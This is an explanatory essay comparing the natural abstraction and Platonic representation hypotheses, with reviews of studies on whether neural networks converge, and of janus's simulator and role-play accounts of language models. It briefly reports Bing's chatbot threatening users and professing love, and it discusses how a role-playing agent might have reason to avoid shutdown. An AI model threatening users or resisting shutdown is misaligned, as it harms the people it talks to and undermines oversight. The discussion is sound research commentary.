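"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" models the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns each event into a caption. These observations are *bijective*, meaning that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event.

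A *contrastive learner* then receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from moments picked at random, and it has to guess which are which. It does this by adjusting its representation until the inner product of two observations matches the odds that they belong together, on a logarithmic scale. For the best possible guesses, the kernel equals the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations, apart from a constant:

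PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would by chance. For example, if lightning and thunder each occurred in 1 percent of moments and were unrelated, they would coincide 0.01 percent of the time. If they instead coincide 0.5 percent of the time, the ratio is 50, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.9.

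Each event has exactly one picture, so two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events they show. The same is true of captions. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions therefore learn the same kernel, which is also the kernel of the events themselves.

The proof covers certain contrastive learners, but language models normally learn by next-token prediction. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence. They also accept that real observations are rarely bijective. Words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two representations become similar only up to a limit that depends on how much information the inputs share and on each network's capacity.

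### Claim by claim

| | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Platonic representation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | A wide variety of minds and machines, including people | Neural networks that perform many tasks, more so as they improve |
| What do they have in common? | Summaries with the same information | Judgments about which inputs are similar |
| Why? | Noise and chaos leave little information that is useful at a distance | Many tasks, capacity and a bias toward simplicity |
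| Does the summary leave details out? | Yes, nearly all of them | Not in the idealized proof |
| Are the concepts discrete? | Roughly | No claim |
| Are they human concepts? | Yes | No claim, though some evidence points that way |

The two hypotheses overlap in Wentworth's convergence claim, which Chan, Lang and Jenner call universality. If very different networks come to represent the world in similar ways, that gives the claim some support. But the rest of Wentworth's hypothesis could still be false, and the mathematics behind the two hypotheses has little in common.

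The co-occurrence proof by Huh and colleagues applies only when pictures and captions contain the same information. Wentworth's definition is most useful when two observations contain different information, because a natural latent captures what they share. For the tickets, the natural latent was the letter. Neither ticket reveals the other's digit, so they are not bijective views of one event and the proof doesn't apply to them.

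In the idealized world of pictures and captions, either a picture or its caption is enough to identify the event, so their natural latent is the whole event in every detail. This latent satisfies both conditions, but it is useless as an abstraction because it leaves nothing out. The proof therefore does not use abstractability, the claim with which Wentworth's hypothesis begins.

The weaker hypothesis that Huh and colleagues suggest is closer to Wentworth's because it also depends on shared information. However, their limit is only an amount of information, while a natural latent is a particular quantity that each observation reveals. The heights of the father and son share a measurable amount of information even if they have no natural latent.

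Another difference is that Alice and Bob each have a model of both observations and make the same predictions about them, whereas a vision network and a language network each learn from only one kind of data. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore doesn't imply that the two networks will converge, even where a picture and its caption have a natural latent.

Identical kernels also would not show that networks have discrete concepts. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed s and temperature t as the pair (s, t), while another stores the blends (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, which leaves all inner products unchanged. The two networks therefore have the same kernel, although only the first stores speed and temperature separately.

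### Agreement without human concepts

Networks could agree with one another and still not use the concepts that people use. A sofa usually appears near cushions and a television, and an office chair near a desk and a monitor. If sofas and office chairs rarely appeared together, a network whose kernel matched PMI perfectly would put the office chair closer to the monitor than to the sofa. People also connect the chair with the monitor, but they have a concept of things to sit on, which this kernel would not group together. Every network could converge on the true statistics of the world, as Huh and colleagues predict, and human-compatibility could still fail for that concept.

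Real networks learn many human categories, and Huh and colleagues report some similarities between networks and people that go beyond categories. They derived one arrangement of colors from which colors occur together in photographs and another from how language models represent color words, and both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. They also review evidence that networks resemble the brain in how they represent images, perhaps because both face similar tasks.

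This supports human-compatibility to some extent, but there are other explanations. Language models learn from text written by people, so a model can pick up a human concept from how people use language, whether or not it is a natural abstraction. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

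Networks may even converge on a mistake. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, stronger networks trained on the same data might become alike only because they are better at picking up its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different data is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between vision and language networks is better still. Whether networks agree in this way depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

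### The same information in a different form

The opposite can happen as well. Suppose two networks each store one number for the temperature of a room:

| | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Network B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Each number in one network determines the number in the other, so they contain the same information. If the temperature is a natural latent, both networks encode it. But the two networks differ in which temperatures they represent as similar. Network A puts cold next to cool, while network B puts cold between warm and hot. No two temperatures that are neighbors in A are neighbors in B.

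Four numbers are easy to translate with a short table. If a one-way permutation replaced this simple scrambling, the networks would still have the same information, but translating between them would be practically impossible. This would count as a success under Wentworth's mathematics but as a failure to converge for Huh and colleagues.

The formal claims are only loosely analogous, since each result can hold where the other fails. But this difference makes the academic work useful to Wentworth. If two networks have identical kernels, a rotation or reflection is enough to turn one set of representations into the other. Evidence of similar kernels therefore bears on whether shared concepts would be easy to find and translate, which Wentworth conceded in 2023 was a gap in his theory.

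### Where the ideas came from

Machine learning researchers studied convergence several years before Wentworth wrote about it. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a simple trainable layer in between. If the combined network works well, the two halves must represent images in compatible ways. According to Huh and colleagues, the combined network still performed well when one of the original networks had been trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize places. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

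Around the same time, *Convergent Learning* directly examined whether different neural networks learn the same representations. Its results were mixed. According to *Natural Abstractions*, it found several features that appeared in one network but not in others. The research question is called convergent learning, after the earlier paper, and interpretability researchers also call it the universality hypothesis.

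By 2019 Kornblith and colleagues had observed that networks become more alike with scale. In 2021, the year Wentworth announced his project, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak extended the method of joining networks together and described what they called the *Anna Karenina scenario*, in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The name refers to the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that all happy families are alike.

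Huh and colleagues define their hypothesis by reference to an earlier academic one, the Anna Karenina scenario. They claim that we are in this scenario and that the representation on which successful networks converge reflects the statistics of the real world. They also connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth. Wentworth's hypothesis is related to the old philosophical debate about natural kinds, which asks whether our categories follow real divisions in nature. One reader made the connection to Plato separately, answering Wentworth's 2021 announcement with a comic poem about Plato's forms.

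The Platonic paper began with conversations in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. ChatGPT had come out a few months before. Larger models clearly did better at many tasks, but it was not clear why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's lab at MIT, met regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how scale might affect representations. About a year later, they decided to write the paper.

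Some of the main ideas in the Platonic representation hypothesis came from the group's earlier research. Isola used pointwise mutual information to group parts of images in 2014 and wrote his 2015 doctoral thesis on finding structure in co-occurrences. Wang and Isola published on contrastive learning in 2020, and Huh, Cheung, Isola and others published on the simplicity bias in 2023. The co-occurrence work predates all of Wentworth's posts on natural abstractions.

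In his interview on AXRP, Wentworth traced his questions to systems biology and financial markets. Biologists described the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and pursued goals, but their detailed models were large systems of equations in which nobody could find a goal or a picture of the world. Wentworth compared this to looking inside a neural network. He wanted a general method for finding a system's model of the world in its low-level workings, and a theory of abstraction was part of that.

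### Who cited whom

The Platonic paper's reference list contains no forum posts. The researchers could still have heard of Wentworth's idea, which had been public for more than two years when their conversations began. But no shared author, acknowledged influence or borrowed term connects the two, and the academic sources are enough to explain the paper. The two groups most likely developed their versions separately.

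Wentworth didn't cite the machine learning research on convergence either, though his posts referred to some work in physics and statistics. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized this gap in 2023 and called the universality hypothesis an especially notable omission. Engaging with that research would have given him evidence and methods, and made it easier for machine learning researchers to see which parts of his work were new.

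This makes the resemblance weaker evidence of foresight. When Wentworth wrote that different systems would learn similar abstractions, researchers had been testing a version of that claim on neural networks for about five years. The claim was also fairly loose. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community considered the Platonic hypothesis obvious and the other half considered it obviously wrong. If half the field found the idea obvious, proposing something similar is weak evidence of special insight.

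Wentworth's more distinctive claims were that abstractions consist of the information that matters far away, and that they coincide with human concepts. Confirming those claims would be better evidence of his foresight, but the Platonic paper wasn't designed to test them. Huh and colleagues drew the idea that the two hypotheses share mainly from earlier research, which they cited. Wentworth seems to have rediscovered it from another direction, although he may have picked it up without remembering where.

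After 2024, forum writers began to cite the academic work. Wentworth and Lorell use the Platonic paper as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, and present their own theorem as a step toward explaining when convergence is guaranteed. This use is fair because they don't claim credit for the finding.

A review of alignment research with ties to the forums has a page titled *Natural Abstractions*, which names Wentworth among the people working in the area and lists MIT's Platonic paper among the area's outputs, alongside *Natural Latents*. Grouping the papers by subject makes sense, but a newcomer could easily conclude that the Platonic paper grew out of Wentworth's program.

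## Whether neural networks converge, and on what

Wentworth's claim about shared abstractions was prescient only if different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do, and that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. Other researchers have since repeated the measurements with more data, different statistics and other kinds of networks. Most found some similarity, but they disagree about its extent and cause.

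### Counting shared neighbors

The main evidence of Huh and colleagues comes from a *mutual nearest-neighbor score*, which measures how often two networks pick the same items as most similar to a given item. Suppose a vision network receives five photographs and a language network receives their captions. The horse in its photograph stands among trees, but its caption says that it pulls a cart. To keep the arithmetic simple, each network represents each item as one number:

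| | Oak | Birch | Horse | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Language network | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For every item, we find the k closest other items in each network and count how many appear on both lists. With k = 2, the oak's neighbors are the birch and the horse in both networks, so the oak scores 1. The birch, the truck and the bus also score 1. The horse scores 0, because its neighbors are the two trees in the vision network and the two vehicles in the language network. The final score is the average:

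(1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8

This score is less impressive than it sounds. Each item has only four possible neighbors, so picking neighbors at random would give an average score of 0.5. With n items and k neighbors picked for each, the chance score is k/(n − 1). The score also ignores distances, so it doesn't matter that the oak is 3 from the horse in one network and 5 in the other.

### The 2024 measurements

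Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 image classification tasks. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models differed more from one another.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and again k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, well above the chance level of about 0.01. At that score, the two networks share fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences.

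They also tried *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two networks' similarities for every pair of items and also runs from 0 to 1. It showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict because it also depends on how a network compares unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason to prefer the neighbor score in practice, but in their idealized proof the networks agree about every pair, including unrelated ones. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the hypothesis is about agreement on all distances, but the neighbor score tests a much weaker kind of agreement.

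### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which a network's size can inflate similarity scores. CKA gives unrelated representations a score above zero, and this score rises as networks get wider, because their lists of numbers get longer relative to the number of items. Depth can also raise the score. Researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, so deeper networks, which have more pairs, are more likely to get a high score by chance.

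Their correction starts by shuffling the captions, so that pictures and captions no longer belong together. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, many times. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. If the real score s is above it, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.375. The correction can therefore reverse the order of two results.

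Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Networks increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighborhoods. Since full convergence would include convergence on neighborhoods, they call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

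Shi and colleagues accept the result for neighbors but doubt that the correction rules out global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best match follows the layer with the highest chance level. If that level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can erase a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but in the Pythia family it changed it only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

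Their experiments also give some reason for caution about neighbor agreement. In the BLOOMZ family, normalizing the representations differently changed the correlation between model size and neighbor agreement from 0.84 to −0.92 at the middle layers. Some families had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. So the direction of the trend can depend on technical choices unrelated to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

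You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate scale from distance, which Gröger and colleagues had changed at the same time. They compared the networks' *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Agreement on which items were linked grew with model capacity, but the trend flattened as they required the lengths of the links to match too. They concluded that networks converge on global structure as well as local neighborhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor result.

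### Larger collections of pictures

In a small collection, two networks may have the same neighbor for an item because there is no better match. If the example above had a thousand more birches, the vision network might match the birch with another tree photographed in the same light, and the language network might match it with another caption that names the same species. Both matches would be reasonable, but they would now differ.

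Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With k = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. However, pairs of two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily reduce the score to almost zero.

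When they scaled k with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent of items, the score for vision and language stayed stable. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on a different set of images. They explain that the ten nearest neighbors out of a million are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. On either account, vision and language models agree about broad groups of things but much less about the details within them.

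Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models by testing 55 models in the original set-up. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, models stronger than those in the 2024 study didn't become more similar to vision models at the predicted rate, and the trend seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-token prediction. These comparisons held the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still raise the limit on similarity.

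Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote the paper. It argues against the idea that language could replace vision, because pictures contain information that descriptions leave out. Its example is that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

Isola and colleagues conceded in 2024 that missing information would limit similarity, but suggested the limit might not matter in practice. CLIP, a vision model trained to capture what images and captions have in common, does well on many purely visual tasks. Koepke and colleagues also credit Isola with the observation that an argument for learning from language alone would work equally well for vision alone.

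The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the missing information matters. Koepke and colleagues tried to supply it by having a language model write longer captions for photographs in 1,000 categories. Extra length helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs by similarity, agreement between vision and language reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models. Longer descriptions don't seem to remove the gap, though the generated captions may miss things that a person would mention.

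This result is less of a problem for natural abstractions than for the Platonic hypothesis. A natural latent of a picture and its caption would contain only information available from both. It might include that the tree is a birch, but not the angle of the light. Wentworth's theory therefore predicts agreement on the broad category and allows disagreement about the rest. But many other theories predict the same, and these experiments did not test whether the shared part meets the mathematical conditions for a natural latent.

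The mismatch in distances is a bigger problem for Wentworth. Networks with identical kernels are easy to translate into one another, but matching neighbors don't guarantee this.

### Models of molecules and materials

Chemistry is a good place to look for natural abstractions, because the same physical laws apply whatever the format of the data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take as input a molecule written as a string of letters and symbols, while others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms.

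For small molecules, the two kinds of models were more similar to each other than the best-matched vision and language models were. The researchers think this is because the strings contain most of the relevant information. The molecules in that test varied little in shape, so strings that showed which atoms were connected left out very little. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that convergence depends on how much information the inputs share.

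Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately also had representations more similar to the most accurate model's, and this trend also held within families of models. Because the comparison was with the best existing model rather than an independent description of matter, the trend doesn't show that the models were approaching a correct representation.

The effect of training data was easier to isolate. On familiar kinds of materials, models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture and different data. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, the models grouped by architecture. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules and produced similar representations that left out important chemical information.

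That last finding shows that models can agree because they are missing the same things. It also counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which these models would already have learned the concepts that apply to molecules in general. Wentworth's version applies only to sufficiently general systems, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models of matter are not yet general in that sense.

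### Networks before training

Another way to find out what causes agreement is to measure it before the networks have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did this with 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Versions with random weights agreed more than the trained models, with an average CKA score of 0.864 compared with 0.612, and a neighbor score of 0.592 compared with 0.435.

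Usama and Chang conclude that shared architecture makes networks similar at first and that training drives them apart. Their CKA figures may be inflated, because they used no shuffling correction and the models' representations are wide compared with the number of problems. But width has little effect on the neighbor score, so it can't explain the whole result. Networks with random weights probably keep similar inputs similar, so two of them could agree because both preserve the similarities in the raw text.

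This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues' claim that trained networks become more alike as they become more capable. But it means that a high similarity score between two trained networks isn't enough to show that they learned the same thing. The score also has to be compared with scores for untrained networks.

The trained models were also more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest mathematics differs because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, whereas a question about science or common sense allows several. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and say it still needs testing.

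In vision, comparing trained networks with untrained ones gives a more encouraging result. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made this comparison using 162 trained models. The more widely a feature was shared among the trained models, the better it predicted activity in the part of a monkey's brain that recognizes objects, with a correlation of 0.74. Among untrained models, the same correlation was 0.06. So untrained networks may also share features, but those features are different and reveal little about the monkey's brain.

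This is some of the best evidence that training leads networks toward representations that animals also use, as Wentworth's hypothesis predicts. The evidence is imperfect because features common among untrained networks also predicted human judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.67. Some resemblance to human judgment therefore seems to come from the architecture or the images themselves.

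### What could cause the agreement

Networks might agree because they have all discovered something about the world, but there are at least three other possibilities. They may have learned from the same data, they may have similar architectures, or the measure may exaggerate how similar they are. Each of these predicts something different:

| Possible cause | How to test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
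| The measure | Shuffle the captions, enlarge the collection, compare fixed layers | Agreement on neighbors survives shuffling, but fine-grained agreement between vision and language is weak |
| Architecture | Compare trained networks with untrained ones | Untrained networks can be very similar, but in vision they share different features |
| Training data | Vary data and architecture separately | In models of matter, data matters more on familiar inputs and architecture on unfamiliar ones |
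| The world | Compare networks that share neither data nor architecture | Vision and language models agree on broad categories |

The last test is the hardest to do well because, although vision and language models learn from different kinds of data, people chose what to photograph and what to write about. In the main experiments, people also wrote the captions to match the pictures. Usama and Chang cite an experiment in which Zeyu Li and others identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. None of the experiments above rules out this overlap as an explanation for the agreement between vision and language models.

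The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim shared by Wentworth and Huh et al. Different networks represent broad categories more similarly than chance would explain, and in the original set-up, more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. However, none of the similarity scores tests the more distinctive parts of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

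### Natural or merely convergent

Forum writers have made similar criticisms of natural abstractions. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike, not because the world divides up in a natural way. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and one that never encounters a laptop won't form the concept "laptop". Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept both cases, but the post argues that a system's goals also affect which abstractions it forms.

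Its main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can change the color of the square under it. One player gets points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, so the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" are useful. Another gets points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle, and needs the concepts "edge" and "middle" instead. Both players see the same grid and have the same memory limits, but they end up with different abstractions. A player with plenty of memory could do without abstractions and store the right action for each square.

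A reply in the comments defends the hypothesis, arguing that systems don't need similar goals to converge. Evidence that different goals prevent convergence would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the goals have to reward general abilities, and the systems have to achieve them. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. Less capable systems would use only some of the natural abstractions.

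On this view, the grid game rewards too narrow a skill to be a counterexample. This answer is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test with today's networks, since a defender can always blame a failure on a lack of generality. It still leaves one prediction, that even weaker systems should not use arbitrary blends of natural abstractions.

The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that learning systems would arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that a change in architecture or training could break the agreement. It draws an analogy with animal evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid also live in the sea but look nothing like them, partly because they have no backbone.

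The post's best example comes from research by Fort and others on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label normal photographs much as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and fooling these classifiers took more meaningful changes. For instance, when a cloud was altered to look like a mountain, the image gained a dark outline and the cloud's white areas became snow. The human-like concept seems to depend partly on the multi-resolution design. A similarity score computed on ordinary photographs could easily miss the difference between the two kinds of classifiers.

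Most of the evidence in this section fits the weaker hypothesis at least as well as Wentworth's. Architecture and training data both affect what networks have in common, as the weaker hypothesis predicts. The networks are also alike in many ways, so their agreement can't show what a very different kind of mind would learn. One commenter objected that the pressures that matter, to predict accurately and to save time and memory, apply to nearly every learner. If so, the two hypotheses would make similar predictions in most cases.

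The difference could matter for AI safety. Some people hope that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have learned a natural concept of goodness. If the concept is only convergent, a model and a person might agree in nearly all ordinary situations but disagree when the model optimizes hard for what it considers good, just as the classifier and the person disagree about the altered apple. The post's author doesn't know whether the concept is natural or only convergent. The commenter who defended universal pressures doubted that the human concept of goodness is a natural abstraction.

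### Convergence without Plato

Even if networks converge, they may converge on a human view of the world rather than on reality itself. *An Ontology of Representations*, another forum post, argues that current systems are converging on the statistics of the world at human scale, as people measure it with their instruments and describe it in their theories. For instance, a network trained on telescope images learns about the sky only through the telescopes that people decided to build.

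*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophy paper, raises a related objection. It accepts that representations from different kinds of data have similar structures, but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint as a representation of the probability distribution over events in the world. The paper objects that the distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it, and that "knowledge" of the distribution needs explaining. The co-occurrence proof partly answers this by identifying a definite endpoint, but only for an idealized world, so it is still fair to ask what real networks are approaching.

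*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses an older puzzle about mental representation, the disjunction problem. Suppose part of an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. We could say that this activity represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or that it correctly represents "a horse or a cow on a dark night". Both descriptions fit a record of when the activity occurs. Similarity scores have the same limitation, since they measure how similarly two networks respond but not what their representations are about.

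The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would look at how a system uses its representations in a task. In a small test of this kind, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models seemed to encode some of the same information, but perhaps not much. Removing that information from a model changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of its answers, depending on the problems tested. The models apparently made little use of it, though there may not have been much to remove.

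## Simulators and role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, unlike Huh and colleagues, credit a forum post, "Simulators", with some of their central ideas. Their paper clearly drew on the post, but it is harder to tell what the paper added, whether anyone else reached the idea independently, and whether experiments support it.

### What next-token training rewards

Janus's argument starts from pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

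Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" 80 percent of texts continue with "Canberra" and 20 percent with "Sydney". If the model gives Canberra a probability of p and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

Suppose 80% of the training text answers a question about Australia correctly and 20% makes the same mistake. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. Raising that probability to 0.99 would make the model's answers better but increase its loss to 0.93. Training therefore rewards a model for repeating a mistake as often as people make it.

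Janus's next premise is that pre-training doesn't reward a model for the consequences of its outputs. The training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't lower its loss by steering a passage toward something easier. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts and training rewards actions that lead to good results. Janus notes, however, that pre-training also adjusts the computation at each token to help predict later tokens in the same passage.

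The training text also comes from people with conflicting aims, and some of it, such as the date on a web page, expresses no aim. A good predictor has to continue speeches by a politician and by that politician's opponent equally well. Janus generalizes this into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own.

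A program generates text with a language model by adding one predicted token at a time. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next and have no goals, although they govern people who do. A failed test reflects what the student knows, not a limit in the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may reflect the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might produce a character who gets it right. Janus calls the model the simulator and the character a simulacrum, and one can be an agent even if the other is not.

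This argument assumes, as Janus says explicitly, that training produces a model that only predicts. If gradient descent instead produced a mesa-optimizer with another objective, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

### Agents, genies and oracles

Before language models, alignment researchers mostly discussed agents, genies and oracles. As Alexander explains them, an agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming.

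Janus argues that a pre-trained model can imitate an agent, an oracle or a genie but is none of them. In a story about a detective and a murderer, the model produces two agents with opposite goals, and both disappear when the scene ends. As an oracle it is unreliable, because training rewarded realistic text rather than true answers. It may follow a question with more questions if the prompt looks like an exam. A model can also carry out orders like a genie, but obedience is only one of many patterns in human writing.

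Janus also rejected the view, held by some heavy users of these models, that they are agents with the single goal of playing roles well. In janus's view, the model role-plays without any underlying agent. An agent with that goal would have reason to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down, and pre-training rewards none of these.

Parts of this were already circulating before janus's post. The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release in 2020 that it resembled "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". It also quotes Jean Baudrillard's much older book *Simulacra and Simulation*, a source for its vocabulary. A later forum post, *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work*, says that researchers were slowly absorbing the observation anyway, and credits janus with developing it into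 a detailed framework.

### Does a predictor have to simulate?

One LessWrong reviewer called the framework's core thesis wrong, arguing that predicting a text often requires something other than simulating how it came about. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list could have started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. Simulating the author wouldn't help, because the author never factored anything.

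Zack M. Davis replied that the reviewer had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors, that they probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and that janus should perhaps have chosen another word. But Davis still found the distinction between the model and its characters useful. For instance, the assistant that people talk to in ChatGPT or Claude is a simulacrum and not the AI itself.

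Another commenter more precisely described generating text as a simulation whose "world" is the text. The model has learned how one state of the text leads to the next, and it doesn't need an internal model of the whole Earth. This reading is consistent with the example of the prime factors, but it is a weak claim, since almost any program that writes one token at a time would qualify. In janus's account, goals belong to the characters and the model has none of its own, and this is the part that could turn out to be false.

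### Role play and the game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. To make a simple chatbot, a developer gives a pre-trained model a hidden prompt that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample conversation, like the opening of a script. A program then alternates the user's messages with the model's continuations. The model continues the script in character, but the conversation also becomes part of the script, so users can change the character, deliberately or not.

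Role play offers a simple explanation for why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for one of them in early 2023. The training text is full of rejected lovers and rogue AIs, and a conversation can prompt the chatbot to play either role. Shanahan and colleagues want people to be able to describe such behavior with ordinary words like "believes" without concluding that the chatbot has a human mind.

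They also point out a weakness in the role-play metaphor. An actor usually studies one part in advance, whereas a chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theater. Strictly speaking, they say, the chatbot never settles on one character but maintains a *superposition* of simulacra, a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it. A simple chatbot has nowhere to store a choice, so it gives answers consistent with its earlier ones.

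To see what this means, suppose that only four objects are possible and that the model gives them these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Teapot | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| After "Is it alive?" "Yes" | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

An ideal predictor would answer yes to "Is it alive?" 60 percent of the time, because the cat and the dog together have a probability of 60 percent. If the user then gives up and asks for the object, the answer is "cat" two-thirds of the time. Over many games that go this way, the share in which the model says yes and then names the cat is

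0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4

A player who chose in advance with the same probabilities would have picked the cat exactly as often. A single game therefore can't show whether the chatbot chose an object in advance.

The chatbot's answers differ from those of a player who had secretly chosen an animal only when the user regenerates the last answer. A player who had chosen the cat would name it every time, but the chatbot names the dog in one attempt out of three. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is not fixed in advance either. Each line of dialogue rules out some characters and leaves the rest possible.

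They add in a footnote that a developer could easily change this by letting the chatbot write down its object in a hidden monologue. The example therefore shows how basic text generation works, but not the limits of what a system built around a language model can do.

### Apparent deception and self-preservation

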